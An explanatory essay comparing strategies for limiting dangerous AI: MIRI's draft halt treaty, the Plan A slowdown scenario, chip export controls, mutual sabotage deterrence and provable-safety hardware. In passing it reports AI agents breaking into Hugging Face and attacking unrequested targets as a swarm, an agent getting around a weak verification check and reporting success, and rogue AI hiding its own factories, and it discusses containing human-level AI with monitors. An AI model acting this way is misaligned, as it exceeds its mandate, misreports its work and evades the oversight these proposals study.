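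The consensus rule reassures the United States and China that neither can use the treaty against the other, but it also makes the treaty hard to enforce against either. The council must agree before anyone carries out a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Read literally, the rule lets either country block inspections on its own territory and veto a finding that it broke the treaty. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. Each might then know that the other was cheating, even if the council could never formally agree on it.

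Other countries, such as India or France, would have no veto. The council could amend the treaty by agreement among its own members, while other countries could only recommend changes. The draft's justification is that power over AI already lies mainly with two states and that a treaty needs both. That explains why those two would have to lead, but it gives the others little reason to accept amendments they had no vote on, and some might prefer to stay outside the treaty.

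### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Members could act against countries that stay outside the treaty. They would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, the draft would let a member sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the facility. It calls these steps Protective Actions. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and could not annex territory.

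A member would need credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence before using force, but the draft makes that evidence fairly easy to find because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This would include a company in a non-member state that trained a customer-service chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state would judge that first. The council would review the decision afterwards, and America or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

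Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a mortal threat regardless of any treaty, so a treaty should specify when force is acceptable and rule out its use as a pretext for conquest. They also expect open warnings to deter more reliably than vague ones. This argument is reasonable for members, who promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. A non-member makes no such promise and might retaliate. If it had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could start a nuclear war.

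### Plan A: develop under a ceiling, then pause

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, shares many of MIRI's fears but proposes a different treaty. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, American and Chinese leaders act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement post, *AI 2040*. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

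Both governments first declare their computing power, and the world stops new training runs while they negotiate. Companies then resume training in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, the pause is meant to let huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Data connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour.

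Once people are confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence then restarts. The date is partly a storytelling choice. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it.

Plan A's approach to research is almost the reverse of MIRI's. Under a rule called Total Research Transparency, companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models but keep the weights private. Nobody can then profit much from a secret breakthrough, and each government can object to work it considers dangerous. But a hidden project could also read everything the companies publish.

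The scenario rejects an immediate and lasting halt, which it calls Plan S, mainly because the treaty would probably collapse. It also estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would probably need more than a decade to become decisive, so a very long halt would give it time to succeed, and dangerous AI would become cheaper to train in the meantime. The scenario instead favors using the years of cooperation to solve alignment, with help from better AI.

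MIRI's researchers see using advanced AI for alignment research as a gamble. The AI would have to be trustworthy already, or people would have to get honest work out of one that isn't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and think it would be hard to tell whether either had been achieved. Plan A accepts the danger because it argues that people can contain human-level systems, even though the same methods would fail against superintelligence.

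A collapse would also do more damage under Plan A than under a halt, because in 2036 the two countries would have far more data centres and far more capable AI. *Plan A* tries to address this with what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its chips rather than let its rival capture them. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable, verification works and scaling quickly brings large benefits. MIRI's draft agreement depends less on such clever arrangements but would have to last much longer.

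### How would the treaty end?

The MIRI draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to continue. The treaty's articles contain no such test, so the US and Chinese governments would decide when to lift the limits.

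Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed other treaties, including the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none sets out a test for when its purpose has been fulfilled. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke then graded seven possible conditions for raising a cap on training compute, using criteria including accuracy and sovereignty. An accurate condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to game it. A condition respects sovereignty if it leaves a state a plausible way out should it change its mind.

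| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
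| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A body sets the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the year before it preparing to race. An incident count could be manipulated, since someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents. A period without incidents while models are restricted would also provide little evidence about how safe unrestricted models would be.

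Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It tracks the danger best, but governments would have to agree on how to measure it. They could ask experts whether AI was safe enough, or wait for a specific achievement, such as useful AI with the kind of safety proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want. They could also require a model to withstand determined attackers. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

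Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing its limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Governments must then approve them, because some will worry about AI more than others and an independent body might be too lax or too strict. If governments cannot agree, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they settled on specific measures. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose limits from the start and postpone only the decision about lifting them.

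A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so a member would be free to respond by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

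Four months gives other states little time to act before a breakout becomes decisive. A member that gave notice could spend those months preparing and start a frontier training run on the day it left. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must also give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is much safer for other states, but it may discourage states from signing.

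The two designs also differ in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's, a government that wants to race again may only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Under MIRI's, either superpower can keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. China could therefore keep America under the limits long after the danger had passed, and America's only lawful way out would mean losing most of its AI chips.

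### Power, freedom and lost benefits

Governments could abuse the powers that a halt requires. A state that knows where every large cluster is, and where AI researchers work, could use that information to control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They reply that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is many decades away, governments would gain surveillance powers long before anyone needs the protection.

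Plan A spreads power more widely among companies, but not much more widely among states. Astral Codex Ten describes countries other than America and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who get access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules.

Research limits also raise a problem of liberty. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and propose it only because a compute cap would otherwise fail. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. Nuclear secrets are also a narrower category than improvements in training neural networks. The same technique might improve both a medical model and a general one, and officials would have to decide which purpose it served.

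A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The MIRI draft keeps today's models and allows specialised ones, so it would not freeze medicine or science completely. But it would give up whatever more capable general systems could add, including help against other dangers such as engineered pandemics. *Plan A* gives up much less. Its slowdown still has the economy roughly doubling every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, and a public dividend supports the rest. These figures depend on the scenario's own economic assumptions and are far outside anything economies have done before.

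How long a delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a halt would remove a 10% chance of extinction in a world of 8 billion people, and that faster AI progress would otherwise save 6 million lives a year. The halt would prevent 800 million deaths on average, as many as faster progress would prevent in about 133 years. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the halt would prevent 8 million deaths on average, and a halt longer than about 16 months would lose more lives than it saved. People who agree about the value of new medicines can therefore disagree about a halt because they estimate the risk differently. Counting future generations would favour a longer halt, while a treaty that removed only part of the risk would justify a shorter one.

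### A treaty that nobody is ready to sign

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* replies that many policies have gained support suddenly, and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds. Having a text ready would then save time. *Plan A* avoids the difficulty by assuming that America makes only good decisions, although it predicts strong opposition to the deal from the leading AI companies. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would come to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, and thought a worried government might simply take over the companies.

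MIRI's researchers also describe a gradual route to their treaty. America and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking their own chips and funding research on verification. Next they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would not negotiate a cap or test ways to check it until the third stage. Other states would join, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth.

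The first two stages would not slow any training run. Meanwhile, models would improve, chips would spread and algorithms would need less compute. Scher and colleagues expect all three changes to make a halt harder to enforce. Governments might accept the first two stages soonest, but completing them would use up some of the time in which the full treaty could still work.

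## The case for relying on a lead, export controls and deterrence

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a secret breach could leave the states that comply worse off than if they had never signed. Some people who take the dangers of AI as seriously as treaty advocates do therefore prefer to rely on strength. They want careful states to stay far enough ahead that they can slow down, or to keep the best chips from rivals, or to threaten sabotage against anyone who makes a reckless bid for superintelligence.

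### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the best-known version of this strategy in 2024. He and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, call it the entente strategy. In a passage quoted in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Amodei imagines a coalition of democracies that secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly and blocks its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The remaining rivals would eventually be better off accepting that offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

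Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he thought measures such as transparency laws and chip controls "are not enough". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted as a swarm and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

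Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has already promised to allow. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei believes that a coordinated slowdown would not have to end America's lead.

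His latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes principles for legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. No American law can require a developer in China to hold a model back, so the plan still depends on the United States being ahead.

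A lead gives developers only limited time for caution. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the best Chinese models are only "several months or more" behind, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and Scher and colleagues estimated the gap at about six months. If developers delayed every new generation by the 90 days that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider, two generations would use up a six-month lead. To get a year or two, the coalition would have to widen the gap or persuade China to slow down as well.

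### What China can still buy

America has tried to widen its lead by denying Chinese developers its best chips, but its policy shifted repeatedly in 2026. In January, President Trump eased a ban to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

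Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under tighter control. On 31 May the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for them, even if it is based outside China. An 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy the chips without a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

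H200 sales started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Beijing must also approve imports case by case, and in August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one company's full allowance could carry out the hundred-day run in the earlier example. Engineers in China could direct such a run remotely.

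Remote access was the larger gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November, days before the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters also need licences for five more countries, which the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), named as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

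The bureau said the rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day wait.

| Source of computing power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents | Any company with a Chinese parent needs an American licence |
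| Nvidia's H200 | Washington licenses sales and Beijing approves imports case by case |
| Chips rented in other countries | Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies on a significant scale |
| Chinese-made chips | Chinese companies can buy them without an American licence |

How strictly officials will apply the rule is uncertain. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into suspected diversion to China. The administration is also divided over how to regulate sales abroad.

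### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Export controls probably do limit Chinese developers' access to compute, but nobody has measured by how much. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that frontier AI needs energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. An analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Brookings also reports that a lack of compute constrains Chinese developers, but attributes this to limited capital as well as export controls, so some of the shortage could remain without the controls.

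A simple model gives a rough idea of how far denying chips to a rival might set it back. Suppose better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year and leading companies also triple their compute, so their effective compute grows ninefold a year. A rival with equally good algorithms but a third of the chips would then be six months behind, and each further threefold cut in its share would add another six months. A rival with 4% of the leader's chips would be about 18 months behind, which is in the range Amodei wants. If AI itself doubled the pace of progress, however, the same shortage of chips would put the rival only about nine months behind.

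Real developers can do better than the rival in this model, because they can distil stronger models, rent chips or steal weights. Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation as well as tighten chip controls. Denying China chips may also strengthen the Chinese chip industry that the controls are meant to hold back. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the Chinese market. Controls can therefore slow Chinese developers now but give them more reason to become independent later. This makes controls more useful if dangerous AI is a few years away than if it is decades away.

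### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote a rival strategy with former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because the rival would endanger every state if it lost control of the superintelligence and could dominate the others if it kept control. A state that foresees this has little reason to start such a project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

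MAIM conflicts with the original entente strategy, because a coalition that used AI to seek overwhelming superiority would itself be a target. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues criticise proposals for an American "Manhattan Project". They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for America to finish it or lose control of it. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt and a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

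The attacker could escalate in stages, starting with espionage and then covertly corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and, in an extreme case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. The model for the covert stage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

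With the payoffs from the earlier example of a secret racer, a threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the same threshold as for inspections. That threshold is hard to meet because the rival has to notice the project, be willing to strike and succeed in time. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 34%, just above the threshold. At 60% each, it falls to 22%, and the builder can expect to gain by racing. A harsher attack that left the builder with a payoff of 0 instead of 2 would deter at any chance above 20%, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

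Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy to spy on for now. Satellites can see large data centres, and one undisclosed flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a spy also has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. The project they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research fully autonomously rather than merely assisting with it. That distinction was clearer in 2025. Amodei now thinks recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, so a rival would have to choose a point in a gradual process at which to strike.

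Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips do not depend on huge data centres, and that developers may eventually be able to build models beyond today's frontier without such centres. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, suggesting that even after development became less centralised, AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was building a dangerous model. But inspectors need access, so deterrence would then depend on an agreement.

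**Credibility.** A government will be deterred only if it believes that its rival sees the project as a mortal threat. If Beijing regarded AI as an ordinary industrial technology, it would neither threaten American data centres nor expect America to attack its own. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the escalation ladder so that everyone knows what would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that even then there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". Covert sabotage may also go unrecognised, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. This gives an attacker cover, but a government that blames a bug for its failed run doesn't learn about the threat.

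Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project from sabotage. Building a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a government would guard such a project far better than companies guard theirs today, perhaps by using large numbers of AIs to find and fix software flaws. They also note that states have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime. An attacker would also have little time to act. If autonomous research sped up progress tenfold, the project would make more than a year's worth of ordinary progress in the six weeks an attacker might take to notice and respond.

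**Limited escalation.** If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the main option left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there, and the victim might have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by building data centres far from cities and improving cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles. They also want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear attack. These measures would make a strike less deadly but would not prevent a mistaken one.

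Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM overall, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater. They also think deterrence would give alignment researchers more time, but that states might use that time to train AIs to defeat an enemy, which could make those AIs more inclined to seek power. Among firmer critics, Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work", and Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

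### The case against racing

Tegmark thinks the entente strategy would create the race it is meant to win. If the West scales up quickly, he argues, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either reaches AGI before anyone can control it. He expects AGI to come first, because progress towards it has been faster than progress on control.

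Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators require evidence that a nuclear reactor's chance of meltdown is below 0.0001% a year, and he would demand similarly quantitative guarantees before anyone builds AGI. Once America and China both had such standards, they could press other countries to adopt them. He would accept waiting a couple of decades for AGI.

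If both governments already believe that AGI would escape control, neither needs a treaty to refrain from building it. Tegmark's plan is weaker if one of them is less worried, or if they disagree about which AI systems count as tools. That is harder to decide than it was in 2024 because companies now sell AI agents.

A reader of Tegmark's essay identified another crux: whether people should fear loss of control more than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 15% but lowers the chance of lasting domination by an authoritarian rival from 30% to 10%. Racing is the better choice unless losing control would be more than twice as bad as domination. But if racing lowers the chance of domination by only five points, it is the worse choice even if the two outcomes are equally bad.

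Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect only a small benefit from racing. Being one step ahead may not bring dominance. A state might need, for example, AI at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15, and a gap that wide is hard to open. Racing also leaves less time for the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little for a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

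Amodei could answer that a lead allows a developer to stop. This is a good answer for a state that is already ahead and does slow down. It does not justify accelerating to get ahead, since the time lost to haste may exceed the time the lead later provides. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a related difficulty by asking why anyone should assume that America will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

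### Using a lead to get an agreement

Strength can also make an agreement easier to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state which can credibly threaten sabotage can demand inspections, and its rival has a reason to accept them because inspections can show that a data centre is only serving customers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that deterrence might provide more years to solve the problems of safe AI, and that cooperation would make those years more productive. They warn that too much hostility would destroy this cooperation.

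Chips offer a more peaceful kind of leverage. The MIRI draft rewards members by letting them buy new chips, while Hendrycks and colleagues would build controls into the chips themselves. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, stop working unless regularly reauthorised, and connect only to approved chips. Washington could make such features a condition of selling the H200, and treaty inspectors could later use them. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, an aim that China shares. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which America helped secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse.

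It is hard to use chip controls both as leverage and to preserve a lead. China has no reason to make concessions for America's best chips if it expects America to withhold them regardless. But if America shows that it would trade the controls away, allies may hesitate to give up sales of their own. The leverage also shrinks as Chinese chips improve. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser also objects to the rhetoric, noting that Amodei calls China a "grave danger" while hoping to negotiate with it. The letter cites a study that found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats.

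The country ahead in AI can risk restraint because it would have time to recover if the other side cheated. The country behind would not have that time, and a freeze would leave it in second place. China would probably want something in return for accepting that, such as chips or access to American models, but either would reduce the lead that had made America willing to negotiate.

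## Can provable safety restrain developers who ignore it?

A safety proof puts no pressure on a rival, unlike export controls and threats of sabotage. A developer who skips the proof can still build whatever its chips allow. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that solving the technical problems is not enough "if the solutions are not globally implemented", and they leave the politics mostly to others.

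Provable designs might still restrain developers who don't adopt them, in three ways. Verified software and laboratories could resist attacks by anyone's AI. Governments could require chips that run code only if it comes with a valid proof. Safe systems could also become so cheap and trusted that few developers would refuse them.

### Russell's Dr. Evil

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a time when his "provably beneficial" approach has succeeded in theory and in practice. Regulators could then publish design templates, and developers would have to follow one before selling software or connecting it to the internet, much as apps must pass Apple's tests before entering its store. Companies could propose new templates if they proved them safe. Russell expects the software industry to resist, and hopes it will not take a disaster the size of Chernobyl to overcome that resistance.

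These rules would not stop Dr. Evil, Russell's name for someone plotting world domination from a secret bunker. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states would all have reasons to get around them. Russell worries more that they would give badly designed machines evil objectives and access to weapons, and then lose control of them, than that their schemes would succeed. If Russell is right, even Dr. Evil would be better off with a machine he could control. But he would want it to obey him, so a proof that it served humanity's preferences would make it less appealing to him.

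Russell still favours regulation, as he favours laws against murder, even though some people will break them. He thinks enforcement will be the hard part. He cites an estimate that cybercrime was already costing about $600 billion a year, and expects highly intelligent malware to be much harder to defeat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested using beneficial superintelligent AI to find and destroy malicious AI. Russell would use such tools, but is not reassured by the prospect of people sheltering in bunkers while superintelligences fight.

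He would rather stop malicious AI early, starting by campaigning internationally against cybercrime and expanding the Budapest Convention, the existing treaty on the subject. Governments could later use the same organisation against uncontrolled AI. That might work against a criminal gang in a member country, where the local police can make arrests, but it would do much less about a government building the AI itself.

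### How much risk a few developers can carry

Suppose each reckless developer has a chance r of causing a catastrophe in any year. The probability that m such developers all avoid causing one for T years is (1 − r)^(mT), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)^(mT).

| Reckless developers | Yearly risk from each | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 64% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% |
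| 5 | 2% | 40% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 27% |
| 1 | 18% | 63% |

If nine of the ten developers adopt safe designs, the risk of catastrophe falls from about 64% to about 10%. That is a large reduction, but few people would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from any other industry. The last developer to adopt safe designs also lowers the risk more than the first does, by nearly ten percentage points compared with about four.

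The remaining developer may also speed up. It could buy chips the others no longer need, or treat their caution as a chance to overtake, as the laggard does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If its yearly risk tripled to 6%, the five-year risk would be about 27%. If its yearly risk reached 18%, it would be about as dangerous as the original ten developers combined.

The formula assumes that r stays constant and that the developers' failures are independent. If all ten used the same flawed model and failed at the same moment, ten would be no more dangerous than one, so converting nine would not reduce the risk. The formula also assumes that converted developers are perfectly safe. If each of the nine still had a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, perhaps because of a mistake in a specification, the total risk would be about 14% instead of 10%.

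With open-weight models, the number of users matters more than the number of developers. Suppose a company publishes a capable model and 1,000 groups each have a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The risk of a catastrophe over five years would be about 39%, even if every other developer had adopted safe designs.

### Targets that resist anyone's AI

Better defences might halve the yearly risk from each of ten developers without their consent, which would help about as much as converting five of them to provable safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. In their bioterrorism example, they would require safety proofs from the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the DNA synthesiser and the drones that spread the virus. A terrorist with an unrestricted model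 and his own chips could evade the first two checks, but he would still need a DNA synthesiser and could not use one that requires a proof of safety.

It is also easier to prove that a target is secure than that an AI is harmless. In a discussion of Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover every system the program might reach. The reader thinks it would be much easier to prove that a piece of software behaves as intended whatever anyone sends it, because its makers can inspect the code. Omohundro replies that protecting infrastructure against AI attacks is his main aim.

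Attackers are already using models that no safety proof restrains. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine automated hacking tools, originally built for people to test their own defences, with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

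The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to harden targets, but many organisations had not taken even these ordinary measures. In a more alarming example from Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

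In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC noted that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. Each fix removes a flaw that somebody has found, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones, so it should hold up better against an AI that searches for flaws continuously.

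Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the cost mainly to the need to write proofs by hand, and reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now outperform systems designed for the task. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified.

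Some defects remained despite the proofs. An encoder for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers was correct for only one choice of parameters, and a key-derivation routine contained a transposition that passed every check. The proofs were valid, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

Even perfect software leaves some attacks open. It is easy to specify that a computer system admits only users with valid credentials, but a bribed administrator has valid credentials. To guard against such manipulation, Tegmark and Omohundro would build the conditions for dangerous actions into secure hardware, so that no small group could launch a missile or open a laboratory on its own. This protects missiles better than it protects voters or officials from being manipulated. They also want proof that online speakers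 are human, to stop large numbers of persuasive bots, but a real person can still read out what an AI has written.

Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an attacker willing to use enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. A device that erases its keys when someone tampers with it prevents an attacker from taking control, but it also lets the attacker disable it by tampering. That may be acceptable for a DNA synthesiser, which does no harm when it stops working, but shutting down a water supply or a power grid may be the attacker's goal.

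Hardening targets helps least against an AI that does not need anyone else's equipment. Another reader in the discussion of Dickson's essay suggests that a rogue AI could build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro calls the problem of hidden AI "potentially huge". His long-term solution would require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the years before that infrastructure exists will be the most dangerous. A government with its own laboratories and weapons factories could also evade other people's safeguards, and it would not need to hide.

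### Chips that will not run unproven code

Making provably compliant hardware compulsory would restrain a reckless developer at an earlier stage. Tegmark and Omohundro note that when Meta shared a powerful language model with academic researchers, someone leaked the weights within a week. Anyone with the weights can run the model on an ordinary chip, but compliant hardware would not run it without a proof, so the leak would do much less damage.

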